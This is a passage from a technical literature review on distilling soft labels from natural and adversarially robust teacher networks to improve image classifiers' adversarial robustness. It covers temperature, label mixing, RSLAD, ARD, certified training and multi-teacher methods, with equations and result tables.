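Chen and Lee expect the best temperature to vary with the dataset and the architecture. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 are so confident that their outputs need a temperature well above 1 to give the other classes noticeable probability. On ImageNet, the outputs may already be soft enough. Chen and Lee published a temperature sweep only for CIFAR-10, so their results don't test this.

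A single temperature is also a compromise within one dataset, because a clear picture of a ship needs no softening, while a picture that could be a cat or a dog may need a lot. Chen and Lee suggest that future methods could use a second classifier to find the ambiguous images and set a temperature for each one.

### Calibrating the label

Dong and colleagues have a more principled way to choose the temperature, and they combine it with mixing in the true label. Their teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student. It sees the adversarial image $x'$, and its output at temperature $T$ is mixed with the one-hot label $y$:

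$$q(x')=m\,p^{T}(x')+(1-m)\,y$$

Here $m$ is the weight on the teacher's output. In this method, label quality means closeness to the true class probabilities of the adversarial image. Dong and colleagues measure this closeness by total variation distance, which does not show whether a closer label also makes the student more robust.

Their first theorem states that, for images the teacher classifies correctly, some temperature brings the teacher's output at least as close to the true probabilities as it was before scaling. As stated, this is trivial, because a temperature of 1 leaves the output unchanged. The proof contains a more useful result, which compares the scaled output with the one-hot label.

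Suppose the true probabilities for an adversarial picture are 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck. The one-hot label is 0.30 away from them. As the temperature rises from zero, the teacher's probability for cat falls smoothly from 1 towards one third, so it equals 0.70 at some temperature. With teacher logits of (10, 5, 0), that temperature is about 4.4, and the output is (0.70, 0.23, 0.07), which is only 0.02 away from the true probabilities.

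The proof works for any ranking of the wrong classes. If the teacher confuses the dog with the truck and outputs (0.70, 0.07, 0.23), the distance is 0.18, still less than 0.30. Label smoothing of the same strength gives (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), and the distance is 0.10. The theorem therefore shows why a suitable level of confidence helps, but it doesn't show that a teacher is better than label smoothing, and a teacher that ranks the wrong classes badly can be worse.

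The second theorem covers images that the teacher misclassifies. Changing the temperature can't correct these, since the wrong class keeps the highest probability, but mixing in the true label can. Suppose the teacher outputs (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) for the same picture, which is 0.40 from the true probabilities. With $m=0.43$, the mixed label is (0.70, 0.21, 0.09), which is 0.04 away. The theorem assumes that one class has a true probability of at least one half, and its proof also assumes that the assigned label is that class. If the attack has changed the image so much that people would call it a dog, mixing in the assigned label "cat" makes the soft label worse.

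Nobody knows the true probabilities of real adversarial images, so Dong and colleagues choose $T$ and $m$ to minimise the average negative log probability of the correct class on attacked validation images. In expectation, this loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Unlike the LTD loss, it does not inherently favour low-entropy labels.

Mixing complicates the search because, if the formula used each validation image's own label as $y$, the best choice would always be $m=0$, which reproduces that label exactly. Dong and colleagues therefore replace $y$ during the search with the output of a network that has overfitted the one-hot training labels. This output stands in for the overconfident label that a similar training image would have received.

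The search chose temperatures between 1.23 and 1.53 for standard adversarial training of a ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues compared the resulting labels with one-hot labels and with labels at fixed values taken from earlier work. The first accuracy column shows AutoAttack accuracy at the best point in training, and the last column shows how much of it was lost by the end of training.

| Training | Temperature | Weight on teacher | Best robust accuracy | Loss by end of training |
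|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-hot | – | – | 47.35% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 2 | 0.50 | 48.76% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10, automatic | 1.47 | 0.80 | 49.05% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, one-hot | – | – | 24.79% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100, fixed | 2 | 0.50 | 25.77% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100, automatic | 1.53 | 0.83 | 26.36% | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 with TRADES, one-hot | – | – | 48.50% | 2.97 |
| CIFAR-10 with TRADES, fixed | 2 | 0.50 | 48.74% | 1.22 |
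| CIFAR-10 with TRADES, automatic | 1.12 | 0.82 | 48.75% | 0.36 |

Tuning the two values matters most for robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, the fixed values raise robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.41 points, and the automatic values raise it by 1.70. But with the fixed values, robust accuracy then drops 2.43 points by the end of training, while the automatic values nearly eliminate this drop. The pattern was the same with larger networks. For example, a WideResNet-34-10 lost 6.25 points by the end of training with one-hot labels, 2.14 with the fixed values and 0.46 with the automatic ones.

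With TRADES, the soft labels reduce overfitting but raise the best robust accuracy by only 0.25 points. This may be partly because TRADES already aligns the adversarial output with a soft target, the student's own clean output. LTD is also built on TRADES, so temperature should have a modest effect on its best robust accuracy.

The automatic choice doesn't transfer easily to a natural teacher. If the teacher is given the adversarial image, it will often be wrong, and the search would have to put most of the weight on the one-hot label. If it is given the clean image, the search can only fit the true probabilities of clean images. A natural teacher that is right about 95% of the time should then have an average confidence of about 95%, but the LTD label at temperature 5 typically gives its top class only about 0.66. If temperature 5 is best for the student, the best label is considerably softer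 than the most accurate one, but LTD's results vary too little between temperatures 2 and 8 to show whether 5 is best.

### Labels from an averaged copy of the student

Soft labels can also come from a method that does not need a separately trained teacher. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) take them from a copy of the student whose weights are a running average of the student's own. After each update, each weight in the copy becomes 99.5% of its previous value plus 0.5% of the student's current value. Their method, ADR, changes both the temperature and the mixing weight during training.

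At each step, the averaged copy classifies the clean image at the current temperature $T$, and ADR mixes its output with the one-hot label:

$$q(x)=m_x\,p^{T}(x)+(1-m_x)\,y$$

The weight $m_x$ is the scheduled weight $m$ minus a correction for the copy's mistakes:

$$m_x=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\Big(m-\big(\max_i p_i^{T}(x)-p_t^{T}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The correction is the difference between the copy's highest probability and its probability for the true class $t$, so it is zero when the copy is right. Suppose the copy outputs (0.30, 0.50, 0.20) for a picture of a cat, where the first class is cat, and $m$ is 0.7. The difference is 0.20, so $m_x$ is 0.7 − 0.20 = 0.5 and the label is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). The true class gets the highest probability for any $m$ below 1.

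The schedules follow a cosine curve between these values:

| Dataset | Temperature, start to end | Weight on the copy, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 to 2 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.5 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2 to 1.5 | 0.50 to 0.90 |

Early in training, the copy's predictions are poor, so ADR flattens them with a higher temperature and gives the true label more weight. As the copy improves, ADR lowers the temperature and gives the copy's predictions more weight. These two changes partly offset each other, because lowering the temperature sharpens the mixed label while reducing the true label's share softens it.

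ADR raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on every dataset, both with standard adversarial training and with TRADES. These are AutoAttack results at the best point, with the loss by the end of training:

| Dataset and method | One-hot, best | ADR, best | One-hot, loss by end | ADR, loss by end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 48.81% | 50.38% | 5.62 | 3.20 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 51.02% | 1.93 | 0.62 |
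| CIFAR-100, standard | 24.95% | 26.87% | 5.29 | 2.64 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 26.42% | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, standard | 18.06% | 19.46% | 2.20 | 0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, TRADES | 17.35% | 19.17% | 0.95 | 0.31 |

ADR's gain in robust accuracy is larger than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues trained the standard CIFAR-10 models five times each and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. The one-hot models averaged 52.60% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the ADR models averaged 54.91%, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Natural accuracy differed by at most 0.02 points. If LTD students vary by a similar amount, the differences between temperatures 2, 3 and 5 in Chen and Lee's sweep are well within the range expected from chance.

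Some of ADR's benefit overlaps with that of other techniques. With weight averaging and AWP already in use, ADR added 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.14 on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-18. When training also used TRADES, adding ADR lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues suggest that softer targets help less when TRADES already supplies them.

In their ablations, Wu and colleagues compared fixed temperatures and mixing weights with the schedules. Natural accuracy was best with a temperature of 3 and relatively little weight on the copy. Robust accuracy needed a moderately large weight on the copy and a suitable temperature, and changing both during training improved it further. They also included label smoothing as the limit of infinite temperature. LTD lacks this control, although Wu and colleagues used it to test the outputs of a robust copy rather than those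 of a natural teacher.

Starting ADR from a naturally trained network gave 49.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.38% from random weights. The first soft labels in that run came from a network whose training was still almost entirely natural, but the student started from the same weights, so the experiment can't show whether the labels or the starting weights lowered the accuracy.

The correction for mistakes would work unchanged with a natural teacher, though it would rarely be needed. Mixing a fixed share of the true label into LTD's labels would also be simple, but Chen and Lee didn't test it.

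ADR's reason for using schedules does not apply to a fixed, naturally trained teacher. ADR starts with a high temperature because its teacher, a copy of the model being trained, is poor at first, whereas a natural teacher stays equally good throughout training. A schedule might still help for another reason, such as the student learning better from softer targets early in training, but ADR's results are not evidence of that for a fixed teacher.

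The most important difference is that ADR's copy is robust. Its confidence follows the student's, so the label is never far from what the student can achieve. Wu and colleagues warn against learning from natural networks on clean images, because robust networks aren't highly confident even on those. A higher temperature partly addresses this by lowering the teacher's confidence. They add that a separately trained teacher can be almost certain about some images and unsure about others, so one temperature can't easily control how soft its labels are.

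### Sharpening

Lowering the temperature and mixing in the true label both move a soft label towards one-hot. Mixing keeps the probabilities of the wrong classes in the same proportion, but a lower temperature makes the most probable wrong class more probable relative to the others. For example, suppose a teacher gives a picture of a cat logits of 10 for cat, 5 for dog and 0 for truck. At temperature 5, the soft label is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Mixing it equally with the true label gives (0.83, 0.12, 0.05), so dog is still 2.7 times as probable as truck. Lowering the temperature to 2.8 instead gives (0.83, 0.14, 0.02), where cat has the same probability as with mixing but dog is almost six times as probable as truck.

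A literature search found no direct test of teacher temperatures below 1 in adversarial training. Chen and Lee's sweep starts at 1, and ADR's schedules never go below it. Sharpening a natural teacher's outputs on CIFAR-10 would probably have little effect. At temperature 1, the typical probability outside the top class is already below one in a million, according to Ullah and Khojasteh. Sharpening could change a robust teacher's outputs much more.

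The nearest evidence for temperatures below 1, which sharpen the labels, comes from a synthetic dataset. Dong and colleagues blended each CIFAR-10 image with an image of another class and used the proportions of the blend as its true class probabilities. For each correctly classified image, they then computed the temperature that brought a network's output closest to those probabilities. Most of the best temperatures lay between 0.5 and 1.5, so sharpening improved the label for some images. They measured only this distance and did not train a student on the sharpened labels.

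With a robust teacher, the sharpest labels that Goldblum and colleagues tried produced the least robust student. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2 on clean images, with the same temperature for both networks. Accuracy under PGD was 35.44% at temperature 1 and between 38.21% and 38.65% at temperatures from 10 to 100. The flat result above 10 would be expected if distillation at high temperatures approaches direct matching of logits. Mixing in the true label reduced robustness far more than sharpening did in the same setting, where the teacher's outputs were the student's only source of robustness.

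Sharpening may help some classes even when it does little for average robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Duan et al., 2023) compared two sets of smoothed labels in standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The first took 0.20 of the probability from the true class for every image, while the second took only 0.05 for classes that are hard to defend and 0.35 for easy ones. With the second set, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1% in the two worst classes. The average over all classes barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

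Zhao and colleagues then built a distillation method on this result. It lowers the teacher's temperature for any class on which the student's adversarial loss is above average. They argue that the sharper labels push the student harder, so it learns more about the classes where it is weak.

A simpler possible explanation is that the uneven labels train the student to be more confident about hard classes than easy ones, so it is more likely to assign borderline images to a hard class. That would raise accuracy in the worst classes, lower it in the others and leave the average about the same.

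The result also fits poorly with the ambiguity argument. If classes are hard because their images resemble those of other classes, accurate labels for them should be softer than average, yet the two worst classes improved when their labels became sharper. But Zhao and colleagues also softened the labels for the easy classes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharpening labels for the hard ones.

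### Why softening can help on one dataset and hurt on another

Results from ordinary distillation suggest that softening helps only if the teacher's outputs contain information about the wrong classes. Ullah and Khojasteh trained students on a natural teacher's outputs, without true labels or attacks. As in LTD, they raised the teacher's temperature and left the student's at 1. The table shows the typical probability outside the teacher's top class before softening, and the change in the student's accuracy when the teacher's temperature rises from 1 to 4.

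| Dataset | Median probability outside the top class | Change in student accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0000008 | −1.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.0004 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | +4.7 |

Softening helped most where the teacher already gave the other classes the most probability. Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes, gained less than CIFAR-100, so the number of classes alone doesn't explain the gain.

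Equally confident labels can have opposite effects on different datasets. The same temperature softens labels more on some datasets than on others, so Ullah and Khojasteh raised the temperature on CIFAR-10 to 10, where the median top probability was 0.42, the same as on CIFAR-100 at temperature 4. The CIFAR-10 student lost 5.2 points, while the CIFAR-100 student had gained 4.7. At temperature 12, the CIFAR-10 student lost 6.5 points.

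Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that the benefit depends on how much usable information the teacher has about the non-target classes. Results from three datasets aren't enough to establish this, because the teachers also differed in architecture and one had been pretrained on ImageNet. The amount of probability outside the top class also doesn't measure how useful that information is, since a teacher could spread a lot of probability over the wrong classes at random. Furlanello and colleagues, whose earlier work Ullah and Khojasteh cite, provide more direct support. They found that destroying the structure among the non-target classes removed most of the benefit of distillation.

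The adversarial results fit this pattern fairly well. LTD's gain over AWP was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. When Al-Najjar and colleagues matched students to a natural teacher's probabilities, the students had higher robust accuracy than TRADES only on CIFAR-100.

In LTD's sweep on CIFAR-10, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased the student's natural accuracy by 1.69 points, even though softening didn't help ordinary students on that dataset. Adversarially trained students may benefit from a less confident target even when it contains little information about the wrong classes. If so, a natural teacher's advantage over label smoothing would be larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

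## Why did natural soft labels reduce robustness in other experiments?

The strongest evidence against natural teachers comes from Zi and colleagues, who trained the same student with three kinds of soft label. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 51.49% under AutoAttack with robust soft labels, 47.88% with label smoothing and 42.87% with natural soft labels. The same network reached 49.23% with TRADES and 45.83% with standard adversarial training. The natural teacher left its student less robust than one-hot labels did, whereas LTD students with natural teachers beat published one-hot models. The results may differ because the methods use the labels differently.

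### RSLAD

Zi and colleagues made the comparison within their own method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), which they designed to pass the robustness of a large network on to a small one. For a student $S$ and a fixed teacher $T$, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

Both terms of RSLAD's loss have the same target, the teacher's output on the clean image. The PGD attack also uses this target, searching for the image $x'$ that maximises the KL divergence between $T(x)$ and $S(x')$. Neither the loss nor the attack uses the true label. RSLAD also has no self-alignment term, although a student that matched the teacher on both images would give the same output for both. Robustness was highest when the adversarial term had five times the weight of the clean term ($\alpha=5/6$), and it varied little as long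 as the adversarial weight was at least as large as the clean one.

The temperature is always 1, because Zi and colleagues found no need to adjust it with robust soft labels.

With a robust teacher, using the soft label in the attack matters as much as using it in the loss. Zi and colleagues trained ARD, an earlier method that uses the true label in the attack, for as long as RSLAD, and it scored 49.70% under AutoAttack. Switching only the loss to RSLAD's raised this to 49.94%, switching only the attack raised it to 50.35%, and switching both raised it to 51.49%. Chen and Lee kept the true label for LTD's attack, which avoids wasted steps, but Zi and colleagues got better results with the soft label in the attack, at least when it came from a robust teacher.

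The robust teacher worked best when it labelled only clean images. Its student's robust accuracy fell to 49.79% when the teacher labelled adversarial images throughout. A natural teacher in RSLAD also labels only clean images, so its lack of robustness can't harm the student directly.

### The three kinds of label

RSLAD trains for 300 epochs, but the usual figures for standard adversarial training and TRADES come from 100-epoch runs. For a fairer comparison, Zi and colleagues also ran both baselines for 300 epochs. The table shows natural accuracy at the best checkpoint, then accuracy under AutoAttack at both the best checkpoint and the end of training.

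| Training | Natural | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.96% | 44.73% | 40.99% |
| TRADES | 82.06% | 49.50% | 47.59% |
| RSLAD, natural soft labels | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| RSLAD, label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| RSLAD, robust soft labels | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

Compared with the longer run of standard adversarial training, natural soft labels lowered robustness by 1.86 points at the best checkpoint and raised it by 1.09 at the end. They were still much less robust than TRADES and robust soft labels. Each figure seems to come from a single run, but the gap of more than eight points between natural and robust labels is too large to attribute to chance.

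Zi and colleagues conclude that neither label smoothing nor a natural teacher can improve robustness. For label smoothing, this is true only in comparison with TRADES or robust labels. Smoothing beat standard adversarial training by 3.15 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.93 at the end. (Under PGD, its lead at the end was 5.01 points, so PGD flattered it.)

Label smoothing is an important control because smoothed labels contain no information about the image or about how a robust network behaves. Smoothing did not make the student less robust than standard adversarial training, so the natural labels must have had some disadvantage other than lacking this information. Zi and colleagues note one possible disadvantage, that the natural teacher puts more of its probability on the true class.

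### Natural teachers at temperature 30

Goldblum and colleagues, who introduced ARD, also tried it with naturally trained teachers. ARD trains the student's output on the adversarial image to match the teacher's output on the clean one. These experiments used the true label only to generate the attack, and both networks had a temperature of 30. The students were MobileNetV2 networks, and the attack was PGD with 20 steps.

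| Teacher | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None, standard adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| None, TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Natural ResNet-18 | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Natural WideResNet | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Robust WideResNet | 82.63% | 50.42% |

The same small network scored 0.0% under PGD when it was distilled from a natural ResNet-18 on clean images alone, so the robustness in ARD came from training on adversarial examples. Natural teachers reduced that robustness by 2.29 to 4.39 points compared with standard adversarial training. The two ResNet-18 teachers make a fairly clean comparison because they differ only in how Goldblum and colleagues trained them. The robust teacher's student was 5.61 points more robust than the natural teacher's student and 4.71 points less accurate on clean images.

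The size of the drop in robustness depends on the baseline. The student taught by the natural ResNet-18 matches TRADES on both measures. TRADES is usually more robust than standard adversarial training, as it was for Zi and colleagues with the same small network, so one of the baselines here may be unrepresentative.

Overconfident labels could still be the cause despite ARD's temperature of 30, because ARD applies that temperature to the student as well as the teacher. The student therefore still has to reproduce the teacher's full logit gaps. Ullah and Khojasteh measured a typical gap of 14.4 between a natural network's top two classes. A robust network that gives its top class 65%, and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, has a gap of only 2.8. ARD thus requires the student to maintain a gap about five times as large as a robust network normally has, everywhere within the perturbation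 limit. LTD applies its temperature of 5 only to the teacher, which reduces a gap of 14.4 to 2.9.

### How the designs differ

The table compares the methods that have used a fixed natural teacher on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same group's standard adversarial training, except for LTD, which Chen and Lee compared with a published TRADES model. The figures are for AutoAttack unless marked PGD.

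| Method | Student outputs matched to the teacher | What the attack maximises | Self-alignment term | Temperature | Student network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | Clean | Loss on the true label | Yes | 5, teacher only | WideResNet-34-10 | +2.01 (over TRADES) |
| Without hard labels, logits | Clean and adversarial | Difference between the student's two outputs | Yes | None | ResNet-18 | +3.39 |
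| Without hard labels, softmax | Clean and adversarial | Difference between the student's two outputs | Yes | 1 | ResNet-18 | +2.29 |
| BGAT | Adversarial | Loss on the true label | No | None | WideResNet-34-10 | +2.53 (PGD) |
| RSLAD with natural labels | Clean and adversarial | Difference from the teacher's label | No | 1 | ResNet-18 | −1.86 |
| ARD with natural teachers | Adversarial | Loss on the true label | No | 30, both networks | MobileNetV2 | −2.29 and −4.39 (PGD) |

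All three designs with a self-alignment term gained robustness, and two of the three without one lost it. These results don't show that the natural labels caused the gains, because self-alignment also improves robustness with one-hot labels, and the softmax variant of training without hard labels beats standard adversarial training but is 0.80 points below TRADES.

### Nearly one-hot labels without self-alignment

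The table suggests an explanation for the RSLAD result, though it is an inference that none of these groups tested directly. At temperature 1, a natural teacher's label is almost one-hot on images the teacher has fitted. If $T(x)$ is close to the one-hot label $y$, the RSLAD loss is close to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,S(x')\big)$$

and the attack is close to the ordinary one. This is standard adversarial training with some clean images mixed in. One would expect such training to give slightly higher natural accuracy and slightly lower robustness than adversarial examples alone. Zi and colleagues' natural labels did just that, with 1.06 points more natural accuracy and 1.86 points less robust accuracy than the 300-epoch baseline.

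On this view, most of the gap between natural labels and TRADES has little to do with soft labels. TRADES beat standard adversarial training by 4.77 points over 300 epochs when both used one-hot labels. Natural labels were 6.63 points behind TRADES, so the benefit of TRADES over standard training would account for about 70% of the gap.

Self-alignment could matter so much with confident labels because of the gradients those labels produce. Suppose the student outputs (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and truck on both the clean and the adversarial version of a cat picture. A self-alignment term is then zero and gives the adversarial logits no gradient. A natural label of (0.993, 0.007, 0.000) gives them a gradient of (−0.29, 0.19, 0.10) before weighting, which pushes the student to become more confident on an attacked image it already classifies correctly. A robust teacher's label of (0.70,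 0.20, 0.10) would give no gradient either, which may be why robust labels work well in RSLAD without a self-alignment term.

The softmax variant tested by Al-Najjar and colleagues is the best available evidence for this explanation. Their loss contains the same two teacher terms as RSLAD, with equal weights, plus a self-alignment term. They also used a natural teacher, no softening and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The student reached 49.46% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.87% in RSLAD. Raising the weight on the teacher terms from 0.05 to 0.4, which reduces the relative weight of self-alignment, lowered robust accuracy from 49.91% to 47.26%, almost the same as the 47.17% they got with standard adversarial training. With a still higher weight, the loss would approach RSLAD's.

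LTD's results are consistent with this. Its student still beat the published TRADES figure with the teacher at temperature 1, so confident natural labels did no visible harm when they were used only for the clean output and the adversarial output was trained by self-alignment.

There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. Al-Najjar and colleagues used a different attack and learning-rate schedule and trained for 100 epochs, and their standard adversarial training was 1.34 points more robust than Zi and colleagues' 100-epoch run. So self-alignment can't explain all of the 6.59-point difference between the two natural-teacher results.

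Over 300 epochs, standard adversarial training lost 3.74 points between its best checkpoint and the end, but RSLAD with natural labels lost only 0.79. This counts against the explanation that those labels were effectively one-hot, because the student should then have overfitted about as much as in standard adversarial training. The teacher may have been less certain about randomly cropped images than about whole ones, which would have made some labels softer. That could explain the milder overfitting, but it makes the low peak robustness harder to explain.

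The results of Cui and colleagues limit how general the explanation can be, because BGAT has no self-alignment term and still gained robustness with a natural teacher. Adding one, the squared difference between the student's logits on the clean and adversarial images, raised accuracy under PGD from 55.40% to 55.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.20% to 31.27% on CIFAR-100. Natural accuracy fell by 2.42 and 4.26 points, respectively. If a missing self-alignment term lowers robustness by several points in RSLAD, the effect must depend on something else, such as matching nearly one-hot probabilities rather than logits.

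BGAT's results are also hard to reconcile with ARD's. When the teacher and student both use a temperature of 30, ARD's loss is close to BGAT's squared error between logits, yet natural teachers helped in BGAT and hurt in ARD. The most obvious difference is the student, which was a WideResNet-34-10 in BGAT and a MobileNetV2 in ARD. Goldblum and colleagues list these networks at about 46.2 million and 2.3 million parameters, so the smaller one may not have the capacity to keep a natural teacher's large logit gaps under attack. Another difference is that BGAT's teacher was an ensemble.

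A controlled experiment would use the same natural teacher, ResNet-18 student, training recipe and true-label attack throughout. It would set the teacher's temperature to either 1 or 5, keep the student's at 1, and train with and without the self-alignment term. Each of these four combinations would also need a run using label smoothing with the same average confidence. Every run would need to be repeated with several random seeds and evaluated with AutoAttack.

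If the explanation is right, adding self-alignment at temperature 1 should bring the student's robustness close to that of TRADES. Raising the temperature without self-alignment should make the student at least as robust as label smoothing does. If natural soft labels give less robustness than equally confident smoothed labels in all four combinations of temperature and self-alignment, then the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes are harmful. Zi and colleagues compared the three kinds of label only on CIFAR-10. Repeating the test on CIFAR-100 would help because natural teachers are less certain there, so the explanation predicts less harm at temperature 1.

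### A natural teacher in certified training

More recent evidence against natural teachers comes from certified training, which aims to produce networks that a program can prove robust on individual inputs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the program proves that the network's answer is correct under every allowed perturbation. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

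Adversarially trained networks are very hard to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255. It reached 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

Certified training therefore builds a simple form of proof into the loss. Interval bound propagation replaces each input value with the range an attacker could reach, then computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. These ranges contain every value the neuron could take, but they are often much too wide. If two neurons both equal an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Training on such bounds alone makes networks easy to certify but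 much less accurate.

De Palma starts from CC-IBP, a method that mixes the bounds with an ordinary attack. For each wrong class, the margin is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the wrong one. CC-IBP computes cross-entropy on the mixture

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_{\mathrm{adv}}+\alpha\,\underline{z}$$

where $z_{\mathrm{adv}}$ contains the margins under attack and $\underline{z}$ the lower bounds on them. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds a term that matches the student's features to a teacher's. The features are the activations $h$ just before the last layer, and the term is

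$$\sum_i \max\Big\{\big(\underline{h}_i-h^t_i(x)\big)^2,\;\big(\overline{h}_i-h^t_i(x)\big)^2\Big\}$$

Here $h^t(x)$ is the teacher's feature vector for the clean image. The vectors $\underline{h}$ and $\overline{h}$ mix the student's features under attack with their lower and upper interval bounds, in the same proportions as above. For each feature, the loss penalises whichever end of the range is further from the teacher's value.

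De Palma normally uses an adversarially trained teacher, but also tried naturally trained ones. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Teacher | What the student matches | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.51% | 63.50% |
| Natural | Features | 81.48% | 62.52% |
| Robust | Features | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| Robust | Logits, at temperature 20 | 80.61% | 63.65% |

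Matching a teacher's features raised the student's natural accuracy by about two points, whether the teacher was robust or naturally trained. The robust teacher also raised certified accuracy by 1.10 points, while the naturally trained one lowered it by 0.98. De Palma concludes that distillation succeeds here only if the teacher's features are robust.

Each row is a single run. De Palma repeated the runs with no teacher and with a robust teacher six times, and the confidence intervals imply that a run typically differs from the average by about a quarter of a point, so the 2.08-point difference between the two teachers is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the weight on the distillation term was 2.5 times as large with the robust teacher. De Palma also gives no AutoAttack result for the natural teacher's student, so that student may have been harder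 to certify without being easier to attack.

### Matching features and matching labels

De Palma's result doesn't transfer directly to soft labels, because matching features constrains the student much more than matching labels does. The last layer computes the logits from the features $h$ as $Wh+b$. With ten classes and 512 features, as in a standard ResNet-18, $W$ is $10 \times 512$, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. A student can therefore match the teacher's labels without copying its internal description of the image.

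For example, suppose that the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by the sum of two features, one for ear shape and one for fine fur texture. On a clean picture of a cat, the natural teacher's features are 2 and 3, so the gap is 5. Suppose also that an attack can lower the ear feature by only 0.5 but the texture feature by 6. If a student copies the teacher's features, the attack can lower its gap from 5 to −1.5, so the student predicts "dog".

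A student that ignores the texture, with features of 5 and 0, has the same gap of 5 on the clean image and a gap of at least 4.5 under attack. Label matching gives this student no penalty on the clean image, but feature matching gives it a penalty of $3^2+3^2=18$. CC-Dist also trains the texture feature to stay near 3 under attack, which may be impossible for a feature this fragile.

The logit result in De Palma's table fits this account. With a robust teacher, matching logits raised certified accuracy by 0.15 points, while matching features raised it by 1.10. De Palma suggests that features contain more information and leave the student free to learn a different last layer. If matching features transfers more of what a robust teacher has learned, it may also transfer more of a natural teacher's reliance on fragile patterns. Natural soft labels might then harm certified training less than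 natural features do, but De Palma tested natural teachers only with features.

Matching natural features isn't always harmful. FARE, the method from *Robust CLIP*, matches the original encoder's embeddings, and in most tests it gave more robustness than training on class labels. *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training* (2022) also matches a natural model's features and reports a better balance between accuracy and robustness. It argues that a student has difficulty learning a natural teacher's most accurate features from logits alone. Neither method has to make its network's robustness provable, so the loss of robustness De Palma found may be partly specific to certified training, where a fragile feature also widens the interval bounds.

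## Does combining a natural teacher with a robust teacher help?

Adding a natural teacher to a robust one usually raises the student's natural accuracy, but none of the main dual-teacher methods has shown a clear gain in robust accuracy from the natural teacher. In these methods, the natural teacher labels clean images and the robust teacher labels adversarial ones. Their designers mostly judge a label by how well the student can learn from it, not by how close it is to the true class probabilities.

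### One teacher for each kind of image

In 2022, Zhao, Yu and colleagues proposed Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD) in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*. For a clean image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, the student $S$ minimises

$$w_{\mathrm{nat}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{nat}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+w_{\mathrm{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\mathrm{rob}}(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

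where $T_{\mathrm{nat}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{rob}}$ are the two teachers, both fixed. PGD uses the true label to build $x'$, but the loss does not include it.

The two weights add up to 1 and change during training, because one teacher could otherwise dominate. At each step, MTARD divides each loss by its value at the start of training. The loss that has fallen less gets the larger share of the weight:

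$$r_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{L_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)/L_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)}{L_{\mathrm{nat}}(t)/L_{\mathrm{nat}}(0)+L_{\mathrm{adv}}(t)/L_{\mathrm{adv}}(0)}$$

The weight then moves 2.5% of the way towards that share. If the clean loss has dropped to 10% of its starting value and the adversarial loss to 50%, the adversarial share is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. A weight of 0.50 then rises to 0.508 after one step and, if the losses stay at those levels, to 0.81 after 100 steps. When Zhao and colleagues kept both weights at 0.5, the student did poorly, so a second teacher wasn't enough by itself.

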